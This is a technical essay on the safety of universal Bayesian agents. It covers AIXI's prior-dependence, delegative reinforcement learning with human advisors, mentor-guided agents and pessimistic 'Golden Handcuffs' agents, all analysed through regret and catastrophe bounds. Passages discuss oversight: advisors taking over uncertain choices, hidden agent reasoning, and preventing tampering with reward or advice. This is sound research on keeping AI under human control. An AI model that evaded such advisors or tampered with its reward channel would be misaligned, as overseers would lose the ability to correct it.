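A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). Someone can therefore produce a dogmatic prior just by choosing a machine on which $\nu$ has a very short program.

The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. A predictor with a universal prior makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of digits, and changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant. The predictor sees the next digit regardless of what it predicted, so it eventually corrects a bad prior. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and with a dogmatic prior it never takes the action that would correct its mistake.

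Leike and Hutter used this to show that no comparable theorem holds for AIXI. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight. Only finitely many histories have that length, and $\pi$ has positive expected value after each of them. So one can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that the agent follows $\pi$ for all 459 steps. Its value from the start then differs from that of $\pi$ by at most 0.01 in any environment.

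Suppose someone had proved that AIXI attains a value of at least 0.6 in some environment, whichever machine defines its prior. Then every computable policy would attain at least 0.59 there, including policies designed to do as badly as possible. A lower bound that holds for every machine can therefore be essentially no higher than the value the worst computable policy attains.

AIXI is still Pareto optimal whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. That is, no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If one policy does better than another in some environment, the two must act differently after the same history. There is a computable environment that produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the second policy's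 action and 0 forever for the first's. The first policy does worse in that environment, so it is not at least as good as the second in every environment.

Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on the machine. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if that prior uses the same machine as AIXI. With a different machine, its score can be close to zero, and with at least one machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

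Leike and Hutter found a machine that makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares about only its first $m$ steps. Each program on this machine begins with $m$ extra bits, which determine whether the machine reverses the agent's choices between two actions. The agent's expected rewards, averaged over all possible bits, are the same whatever it does. At the panel with two buttons, it would be as willing to let the minute run out as to press either button.

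Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and a familiar one can each run the other's programs with only a little extra code. This leaves open which machine should count as familiar, and it may not exclude dogmatic priors. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a familiar machine's programs need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the extra code is mostly a description of $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is "do nothing".

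### How recent work describes AIXI

Researchers still cite AIXI's optimality, but with very different caveats. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls it Pareto-optimal and self-optimising, in Hutter's sense. Leike and Hutter's results make both terms much less informative when the class is all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there and the theorem on self-optimising agents doesn't apply. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the safer claim that AIXI is Bayes-optimal, and identifies its incomputability as the problem. Meulemans and colleagues build on AIXI but object that it treats an agent as separate from the world it predicts, although other agents in that world may be predicting that agent too.

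In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AIXI's optimality more carefully. They write that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. They add that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. Their overview of AIXI mentions neither Orseau's result nor the dogmatic prior, although Orseau and Hutter are co-authors.

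They explain that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because any machine can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, but that the choice may matter in practice. This understates the problem for an agent that acts. The fixed amount of code limits a predictor's extra errors, but it doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses by never trying something.

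### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy calls the everyday version of this problem "Bayesian paranoia". Her example is an agent that never lifts its arm because it fears doing so would be disastrous, and so never finds out that the movement is harmless.

This doesn't require a rigged prior. Suppose an agent receives 0.9 per step with its arm at its side. It gives a weight of 1 percent to a world where lifting the arm leads to Hell and 1 percent to a world where lifting it leads to Heaven. In the ordinary world, which has the other 98 percent, lifting the arm would raise its reward to 0.905. Lifting the arm is then worth

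$$0.98\times0.905+0.01\times1+0.01\times0\approx0.897,$$

so the agent keeps its arm down. It learns nothing by doing so, and its weights never change.

The prior gives Heaven and Hell equal weight, but the agent already gets most of the reward it could get in Heaven and would lose all of it in Hell. If its rewards were 0.1 with the arm down and 0.105 with the arm up, it would lift the arm at once. So the higher an agent's current rewards, the more easily a small probability of disaster can stop it from trying something new.

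Cohen and colleagues tell a similar story in which the caution was justified. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great opportunity. Like the agent with its arm down, he had never tested his belief, but he had seen other things fall, which was good evidence that he would fall too.

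### Forced trials and empty certificates

Asymptotic optimality over all computable environments requires the warehouse robot to keep driving into the shaft as long as it survives and has the opportunity. Bayes-optimality doesn't require this, but it permits any of the policies below if the robot expects enough reward from them.

| The robot's policy | Can it be strongly asymptotically optimal? | A prior that makes it Bayes-optimal |
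|---|---|---|
| Never leave the charging station | No | Hell very probably follows if it leaves |
| Work, but stay out of the shaft | No | Hidden rewards in the shaft are very unlikely |
| Keep driving into the shaft | Yes, if it explores everything else enough too | Hell very probably follows if it refuses |

The dogmatic prior thus bears out Cohen's remark that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

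Adding exploration makes the agent less dependent on its prior. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever machine defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. These are the same kind of actions that destroy an agent in the theorem about curiosity.

Bayes-optimality still seems a better target than strong asymptotic optimality. Designers can make a paranoid or reckless Bayesian agent behave sensibly by giving it a better prior, but strong asymptotic optimality requires destructive trials under every prior.

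### Where a good prior would come from

The obvious defence of the Bayesian agent, and of the fixed prior that Kosoy's critic wanted, is that caution is correct when the prior is correct. If the risky lever's date was drawn with the probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' example, no agent could earn more on average than the one that gives up.

But the same defence applies to the agent at the charging station, since no agent does better on average under its dogmatic prior. We call one agent prudent and the other paranoid because we think only the first agent's prior fits the world. The prior also has to be most accurate about the actions the agent never takes, because experience will correct errors about the actions it does take.

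A preference for short programs can't supply such a prior, just as it couldn't distinguish the two buttons on the panel. The child's reasoning about flying suggests that a better requirement would be for evidence about actions the agent has tried, or has watched others try, to bear on those it hasn't. The dogmatic prior puts almost all its weight on a world where nothing that happens while the agent obeys $\pi$ can show what would happen if it stopped.

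Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers train an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as they can collect, instead of looking for the right universal machine. Human records contain a lot about lifting arms and falling down shafts, so an agent that started from such a predictor should be willing to lift its arm and should avoid the shaft. The records are much less helpful about an action that nobody has tried. The agent then has to rely on analogies with other actions, and how far it trusts them still depends on assumptions that the data can't test.

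## An agent that hands uncertain choices to a human advisor

Designers who can't write a good prior may still know someone who could tell the agent what to avoid. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. Her delegative reinforcement learning therefore lets the agent hand any decision to a human advisor. She aims to keep a guarantee of vanishing regret even in a world with traps.

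### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with a finite list of equally weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers both the environment and the advisor, including how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. When the agent delegates, the advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. Kosoy's algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with an added safety check:

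1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the agent draws one hypothesis according to its current weights.
2. At each step, it finds the best action under that hypothesis and checks whether the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list.
3. If so, it takes the action. If there is even one hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, the agent delegates.
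4. It updates its weights on what it has seen, including the advisor's choice, and drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold $\eta$.

The check depends on two assumptions about the advisor. The first is that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The second is that in every state the advisor takes the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$, so the agent will eventually see the advisor take it. Kosoy calls an advisor who meets both assumptions $\varepsilon$-sane.

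Suppose there are three levers. One ends all reward forever, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The advisor never pulls the fatal lever and tosses a coin to choose between the other two. At first, any lever might be fatal, so the agent delegates. If the advisor pulls the lever that gives 0, the agent still can't tell the other two apart, so it delegates again. Once the advisor pulls the lever that gives 1, the agent pulls that one forever.

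On average, the agent delegates twice and loses one reward, so its regret is about $1-\gamma$. If it acted alone, its first pull would be fatal one time in three. If it always delegated, it would be safe but would lose half the reward forever. The agent's regret also depends on $\varepsilon$. If the advisor pulls the good lever only one time in a hundred, the regret is about 0.5 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9999$.

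### The two buttons with an advisor present

Without an advisor, an agent's regrets in worlds X and Y on the two-button panel add up to at least 1. Now suppose an advisor who knows the wiring is available. If the agent draws Y and considers pressing B, it delegates, because the advisor would never press B in X. The advisor presses A if the world is X and B if it is Y. The agent goes to Heaven either way, so its regret is 0 in both worlds, whatever the discount factor.

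The earlier impossibility proof relied on the agent having to act the same way in both worlds. An agent that can delegate must still act the same way in both, but delegating gives the right result in each.

All the agent's knowledge here comes from the advisor. If the advisor presses the wrong button with probability $q$, the agent's regret is $q$ in both worlds, and raising $\gamma$ doesn't reduce it. For regret to approach zero, the advisor must therefore either never make a fatal mistake or become less likely to make one as the horizon grows.

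### From a nearly rational advisor to a merely sane one

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the method, the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon grows. The agent doesn't observe its reward and must infer its goal from the advisor's behavior, hence "inverse". It can see that the advisor pulls one lever more often than another, but not which lever gives more reward. So the advisor must choose the best action more often than any other.

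A parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly the advisor avoids losses. The probability of a bad action falls exponentially with $\beta$ times the share of total value that the action loses. Suppose the horizon $t$ is a million steps and $\beta$ is 100,000. Missing one reward loses a millionth of the total value, so the advisor has to pull the good lever only about 11 percent more often than the lever that gives no reward. The fatal lever loses everything, so the advisor may pull it with probability at most about $e^{-100{,}000}$.

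The theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$. A reader of the post explained this exponent by comparing two kinds of loss. The agent delegates when every action has an expected loss above a threshold, say $1/(\beta t^{1/x})$. It therefore loses at most about $t^{1-1/x}/\beta$ by acting on its own for about $t$ steps. It delegates at most about $t^{2/x}$ times, losing about $1/\beta$ each time. Lowering the threshold reduces the first loss but increases the second. The two are equal at $x=3$, where each is about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, which goes to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

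If the advisor always gives the next reward the same importance, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $t$, and the loss is about $t^{-1/3}$ of the total value. Over $n$ steps, the loss is on the order of $n^{2/3}$ rewards, which is the bound Kosoy reports for the inverse version.

Learning a goal only from behavior also makes it hard to outdo the advisor. Kosoy gives the example of someone who declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for money. An AI that could beat Kasparov couldn't infer from the refusal whether the person expected to lose or didn't want the money.

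*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent see its reward, so the advisor only has to avoid traps and have some fixed chance of taking a nearly optimal action. The advisor who tosses a coin between two levers is good enough here, but would be useless in the inverse version. Because the assumption is weaker, the bound is also weaker, of order $n^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 lost rewards in a million steps, compared with 10,000 for the inverse version.

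The merely sane version is also limited to Markov decision processes with finitely many states, while the inverse version allows general environments. Kosoy found a counterexample that rules out extending the merely sane version to all environments. In the counterexample, the agent gets no reward until it takes an action called "commit". Before that, it chooses between $a$ and $b$ at each step. If it commits at step 1,000, then in one world the share of the next 1,000 steps that give reward equals the share of $a$ among its earlier choices, and in the other world it equals the share of $b$.

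Choosing the wrong letter once loses only one reward, so an advisor who tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$ still counts as sane. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it commits, and by then it is too late. An agent that always chose $a$ would get all the reward in one world and none in the other. The best time to commit gets later as the horizon grows, so the loss never becomes negligible.

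Kosoy generally tries to solve a problem under generous assumptions first and then weakens them. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she says that a later protocol, HTDL, assumes less about the user than either of these versions.

### One run, with its length known in advance

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. Kosoy replied under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically". Her 2019 paper gives a regret bound for each sufficiently high discount factor:

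$$\mathrm{Regret} < C\left(N^6\,\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar\tau$ is roughly the number of rewards the agent can lose through a nonfatal mistake. $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

Suppose there are 100 hypotheses and 10 actions, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar\tau=10$. Even if $C$ were 1, the bound would fall below 0.1 only for a horizon of about $10^{19}$ steps, which at one step per second is more than twenty times the age of the universe. The algorithm may do much better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. So although Kosoy's reply is right about the form of the guarantee, the guarantee offers little reassurance over practical horizons.

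The bound applies to a single run without resets, so the loss from a trap entered at step 10 is counted for the rest of the run. The intervals of $T$ steps only determine when the agent draws a new hypothesis, and it starts each interval in the state where the last one ended. A nonfatal mistake may leave it in a worse position, which can lose it up to about $\bar\tau$ rewards per interval, or a share of about $\bar\tau/T$. The intervals therefore have to get longer as the horizon grows, so that this share shrinks.

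One step in the 2017 theorem's proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. One commenter suspected that this limited the theorem to ergodic environments, but in an ergodic environment the agent must also be able to get back. From the two-button panel, the agent can reach both Heaven and Hell, but it can't leave either.

Another reader raised a more serious objection to the inverse version. Its advisor has some chance of entering a trap, so the agent does too. If that chance is $p$, the agent loses about $pt$ rewards over $t$ steps, so its regret grows linearly. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy, but her theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon. The chance of a trap, $p(t)$, goes to zero as the horizon $t$ grows, so $p(t)\,t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

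The 2019 algorithm also needs this reply, although its advisor never enters a trap. The agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, so it can enter a trap only after dropping that hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance that it ever drops the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$. A fixed threshold $\eta$ therefore allows a fixed chance of disaster, and so linear regret. Kosoy makes $\eta$ shrink in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$, which limits the expected loss from traps to the order of $t^{3/4}$. Because $\eta$ depends on $t$, the designers have to give the agent its horizon in advance.

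A lower threshold also means more delegations. With 100 hypotheses and $\eta=0.001$, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 9.9 percent. Each delegation gives the agent at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and there is only so much to learn. For nine actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limits the average number of delegations to about 121,000, excluding runs where the agent drops the true hypothesis. Halving $\eta$ halves the bound on risk but doubles the bound on delegations.

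Kosoy's reply to the objection is correct, but it concerns a sequence of increasingly cautious agents. Anyone who deploys one of these agents still has to decide whether its chance of disaster is acceptable.

### An advisor who doesn't understand the plan

The critic from the two-button exchange asked why anyone should expect an advisor to avoid every catastrophic action. People may act sanely when left to themselves, but the agent changes the situations they face. If the agent is halfway through a plan to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't judge the next step.

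Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. Even if the agent behaved exactly as the advisor would, its reasoning would be hidden, so the advisor couldn't take over halfway and continue the plan. She suggested a shared diary in which the advisor explains the reasons for each action as fully as possible. In the theory, the diary is part of the environment, and the agent learns to keep it as the advisor does. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that takes only steps the advisor might take wouldn't either.

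The critic thought this was essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw it as an advantage that the protocol would produce transparency without a separate technique. She also said the idea still needed a formal analysis, which might have to assume that writing in the diary has no side effects.

The diary makes the assumption about the advisor more plausible, but the advisor still has to understand the explanation and notice if it is wrong. That gets harder as the agent's plans move further beyond what the advisor could have devised.

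Sanity is also a demanding requirement when a disaster is approaching. Every delay risks a permanent loss, so the advisor must already know the best response. Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes the requirement by allowing the advisor to lose some long-term value in dangerous states. In its example, a catastrophe has a probability of about $n^{-5}$ of happening at each step, and only the right string of $n$ binary digits averts it. The advisor types and erases digits at random, but can nearly always tell whether a finished string is wrong.

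With 30 digits, the advisor would need on the order of a billion steps to find the string alone, while the catastrophe would happen about once every 24 million steps. The agent has a fixed list of candidate strings, so it can type one and let the advisor judge it. The agent's chance of catastrophe is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, a bound that shrinks very slowly, while the advisor's chance of catastrophe approaches 1. This partly answers the reactor objection, since the advisor doesn't have to find a good plan but must still be able to recognize one.

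In practice, the advisor also has to be ready to take over at any step, which is unrealistic if the agent acts many times a second. Designers could group several steps into one larger action, but six steps with ten options each already make a million possible actions. Kosoy also acknowledges that delegating has side effects that her model ignores, including, at the least, the advisor's memory of what they did.

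*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Kosoy's 2019 paper, concedes that her models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It adds that under certain assumptions the method also prevents anyone, including the advisor, from tampering with the agent's reward or advice. The agent avoids harmful changes to its own code the same way it avoids other traps.

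### Predictions that nobody can test

Delegation is most useful when two hypotheses agree about everything until a decisive moment. The agent then asks for help and drops whichever hypothesis doesn't fit the advisor's choice. A commenter objected that this approach seemed to give up on long-term predictions. An agent can check a short-term prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but it can't easily test a claim about the distant future.

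Kosoy replied that she wasn't giving up on long-term predictions in general. Where traps make testing impossible, the agent has to rely on what it has learned from the advisor, and therefore on human judgment. This policy is reasonable, but the advisor's choice is evidence about the distant future only if the advisor has good grounds for it.

For the inverse version, she shows that if the advisor is uncertain about the environment and the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent approaches the policy that is Bayes-optimal under those beliefs. Suppose the advisor at the panel is 90 percent sure that A leads to Heaven, and so presses A. The agent has no regret as judged by the advisor's beliefs, but if the world is Y, it still goes to Hell.

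Kosoy argues that no method can avoid this dependence, because in cases like the panel the designers' knowledge limits what they can guarantee. The designers can still reasonably ask the AI to do as well as their knowledge allows, and delegation lets them pass on that knowledge without writing it all into a prior.

She also concedes that the advisor may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Children can explore freely because their parents keep them away from dangers, and the parents learned about many of those dangers from earlier generations. Evolution may have supplied some of this knowledge, but the chain of advisors has to end somewhere, because humanity as a whole had no advisor.

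## Universal agents that leave exploration to a mentor

Kosoy's delegating agent can approach the best possible policy because its advisor has some fixed chance of taking the best action in every state. Few human experts, such as surgeons or pilots, could guarantee that. Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for all computable environments and set a weaker goal. Mentee only has to do at least as well in the long run as a mentor, meaning a person or policy that can choose actions for the agent. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert.

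An agent can trivially match its mentor by always deferring, but then it can never do better and it takes up all of the mentor's time. The guarantee is therefore interesting only if the agent also defers less and less.

### How Mentee decides when to defer

Mentee has beliefs about its environment and separate beliefs about how the mentor behaves. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. It has no exploration of its own beyond that. Instead, it defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act. Like Inq, it measures learning by how far new observations would shift its beliefs. Its probability of deferring at a given step is

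$$\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{A_m}{m(m+1)}$$

Here $A_m$ is a score between 0 and 1 for lessons of $m$ steps. For each of the latest $m$ steps, including the current one, Mentee takes the information it expected at that point to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, multiplies it by $\eta/m$, where $\eta$ is a constant the designers choose, and caps the result at 1. $A_m is the average of these $m$ values. Averaging over recent steps keeps the probability from dropping as soon as a promising lesson begins. A ten-step lesson, for example, adds at most 1/110 to the probability, and the limits for all lesson lengths add up to 1.

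Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero. The agent has only a finite amount of information to gain, which is also why Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero.

Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict fairly accurately how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. It also predicts the results of its own policy accurately, because it constantly observes them. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed margin, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour. So in the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's, provided its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

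### Mentee in a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the ten-by-ten grid in which Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into traps. Each cell was as likely to contain a trap as a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose with equal probability among one or more of the four directions. There are 15 ways to pick those directions in each cell, which allows $15^{100}$ possible mentors.

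Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the three exploring agents and its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 percent of steps. The mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random, while Mentee could return to a dispenser it had already found. But Mentee was slow to return whenever the mentor had led it away.

The comparison with the other agents was uneven, since only Mentee could call on a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee's prior probably also explains much of its caution when acting alone. It gave each unexplored cell a one in four chance of being a trap, which carries a penalty of 30 per step, while a dispenser gives an average reward of 0.75, so it had good reason not to enter an unknown cell. If it had put the chance at one in a thousand, the possible dispenser would have looked well worth the risk.

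Mentee also can't learn about the environment from the mentor's choices alone, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. If the mentor repeatedly declines to go left, Mentee learns that this mentor avoids going left, but not that there may be a trap there. Kosoy's agent can draw that conclusion because each of its hypotheses covers both the environment and the advisor. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and acknowledge that it could still destroy itself through a bad generalization when it acts alone.

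### A lower benchmark, judged from the same place

The theorem about Mentee compares its value with the mentor's from the same history, so, like asymptotic optimality, it can hold even after the agent has wrecked itself. Suppose Mentee misjudges the open lift shaft in the warehouse and drives in. The mentor would also earn nothing from the bottom of the shaft, so Mentee's value still matches the mentor's.

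The lower benchmark still removes the worst feature of asymptotic optimality, which is that the robot has to keep driving into the shaft for as long as it can. Mentee doesn't have to drive in if its mentor stays out. But the guarantee doesn't rule out Mentee driving in by mistake, so its designers need a second theorem about what the agent does when nobody is guiding it.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

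In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved such a theorem for a different agent. The agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, say 99 percent, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It also draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the modelled mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if all its own plans have a worst case of zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. The safety theorem covers any event that a program can detect within set limits of time and memory, such as the robot flooding the building. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$,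 where $w_E$ is the prior weight of a world identical to the real one except that this event ends all reward. If $w_E$ is one in a billion, bringing the probability below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ within $10^{-11}$ of 1. A long period of mentor-led training before the agent takes over would raise $w_E$, so $\beta$ would not have to be as close to 1. In an online summary with the same title, Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made people confident of its safety.

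### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar pair of results from a simpler agent, a version of AIXI whose prior exaggerates how much it could lose. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. This is equivalent to rescaling the real rewards so that they all lie at the top of the range the agent considers possible, in the top 1 percent if $L=99$.

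Suppose $L=999$ and the agent has learned to expect a reward of 0.8 per step. A new scheme might raise this to 1 or lower it to $-999$ forever. The agent rejects the scheme if it puts the chance of disaster above 0.02 percent. The agent that never lifted its arm was stuck for the same reason, since it already had most of the reward it could get. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately create this condition, and rely on mentors to keep the agent from missing too much reward.

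At each step, the agent follows these rules:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect under its beliefs. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With probability $\eta(t)$, the agent instead gives a randomly chosen mentor a turn of $H(t)$ steps.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

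No real reward is negative, so the expected value can fall to −1 only if the agent assigns enough probability to the imaginary losses. With $L=999$, a 0.2 percent chance of getting the worst reward forever is always enough. Even if the agent would otherwise get 1 at every step, its expected value is $1-0.002\times1{,}000=-1$.

### How often the mentors take a turn

For their main theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen set $\eta(t)=t^{-1/3}$ and $H(t)=\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$. The turns become rarer but longer over time. They have to be long because a mentor's strategy may show its benefit only after many steps. The table below gives the schedule for $\gamma=0.99$. The last column is approximate and leaves out the steps on which the agent yields because its expected value is too low.

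| Step | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The mentors' share goes to zero, but slowly. After a billion steps, which take 32 years at one step per second, the mentors would still be in charge about a quarter of the time. A more short-sighted agent needs less help. At $\gamma=0.9$, the mentors' turns are a tenth as long, and their share at step one million is 19 percent.

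### Keeping up with the best mentor

The capability theorem limits the agent's shortfall, which is how far its value lies below that of the best mentor from the same history. (With many mentors, the comparison leaves out those the agent hardly ever picks.) If real rewards are never negative, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over the first $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$. So for any small $\varepsilon>0$, the number of steps with a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. Ignoring constants and the small $\varepsilon$ in the exponent, this limit is about one step in 10,000 when $T$ is a trillion.

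The exponent comes from a trade-off. If the chance of starting a mentor's turn were $t^{-a}$, the turns would take up roughly $T^{1-a}$ of the first $T$ steps. Rarer turns give the agent less evidence about how well the mentors do, and the part of the bound that covers the resulting errors grows like $T^{2a}$. Raising $a$ reduces the first quantity and increases the second. Both are of order $T^{2/3}$ when $a=1/3$.

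Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but the guarantee is weaker than that term suggests, for two reasons. First, shortfalls are squared, so a shortfall of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. Without the squaring, the theorem implies only a bound of order $T^{5/6}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is still sublinear. Second, and more importantly, each comparison starts from the agent's current position, as with Mentee, so a robot that is already wrecked has no shortfall.

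Still, the theorem improves on the earlier results about mentors in general environments, which gave no rate. It also covers an agent that learns from several mentors with different strengths.

### Doubts that outlast any computable schedule

The agent would be useless if it yielded to its mentors forever, so Ebtekar and Cohen have to show that the probability it assigns to negative rewards falls. This isn't obvious because, as they point out, confidence that *all* future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function under a universal prior.

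The reason is that a short program can specify an enormous number. A world whose rewards turn negative at step $10^{100}$ has a short program, and nothing the agent sees before that step is evidence against it. The largest number that an $n$-bit program can print before halting grows faster with $n$ than any computable function, so no computable function of $n$ bounds how long a doubt with a weight of roughly $2^{-n}$ can last.

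Confidence about the *near* future grows much faster. The agent's prediction for tomorrow is affected by worlds whose rewards turn negative tomorrow, which it can reject the day after, but not by worlds whose rewards turn negative at step $10^{100}$. At each step, the agent gives some probability to a negative or missing reward $s$ steps later. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at most $s\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

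Suppose a program of 100 bits describes the true environment, so that $w_\mu=2^{-100}$. The probabilities of a bad reward at the next step then add up to at most 69, however long the agent runs. On average, the chance of such a reward can therefore be 1 percent or more on at most about 6,900 steps.

This is enough because the agent discounts distant rewards. The expected number of steps on which its value is −1 or less is at most

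$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

or 6.9 million steps for $L=999$ and $\gamma=0.99$. That is 80 days at one step per second. The bound goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the argument doesn't extend to an agent that cares equally about all future rewards.

### No simple event without precedent

For the safety theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen need a definition of novelty that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment. They use the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it grows and halts at exactly the present moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. The moment when the robot first opens the flood valve is novel if a short program can recognize the valve. An ordinary moment during a shift usually isn't, because a short program that could halt there would probably have halted on an earlier shift.

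For every such program, a universal prior contains a world that copies the real one until the program halts and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Nothing that happens before the program halts is evidence against this world. If the program is short enough and $L$ is large enough, this world lowers the Golden Handcuffs agent's expected value to −1 or less, and a mentor takes over. The agent therefore can't ignore the possibility that the next fall into the shaft brings Hell. The destruction theorem relies instead on a world in which the next fall brings a permanent reward of 1, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't ignore.

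Suppose that a program of $K$ bits can decide from the history, including the latest action, whether a certain event has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge2^{K+C},$$

the agent never triggers the event through its own optimizing policy until a mentor has done so. $C$ is a constant that depends on the universal machine but not on the event.

This result holds from the first step and for the whole run, with no leftover probability of failure. Unlike the bound for the 2020 agent, it doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is. So the agent's safety guarantee isn't asymptotic, although its performance guarantee is.

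The protection weakens once there is a precedent. If $L$ only just meets the condition, the theorem covers only the first occurrence, so a single mistake by a mentor can end the protection. A larger $L$ gives more protection, and if $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, at least the first 36 occurrences have to come from mentors.

### What a large L costs

A large $L$ is better for the safety theorem, but the capability bound gets worse as $L$ grows. The table below assumes $\gamma=0.99$, a single mentor and a true environment with a 100-bit description. The last column gives the number of steps before the capability bound improves on the trivial bound, which allows the largest possible shortfall at every step.

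| Bits to describe the event, plus $C$ | Smallest $L$ | Bound on steps with expected value at −1 or less | Steps before the capability bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 7 million | $2.7\times10^{25}$ |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7 billion | $3.0\times10^{43}$ |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 7 trillion | $3.5\times10^{61}$ |

Each extra bit multiplies the last column by about 64. Twenty bits would hold fewer than three characters of ordinary text, yet the bound on safety deferrals is already about 230 years at one step per second. If describing a harm took a thousand characters, $L$ would need more than 2,400 digits. The agent may do far better than these bounds, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

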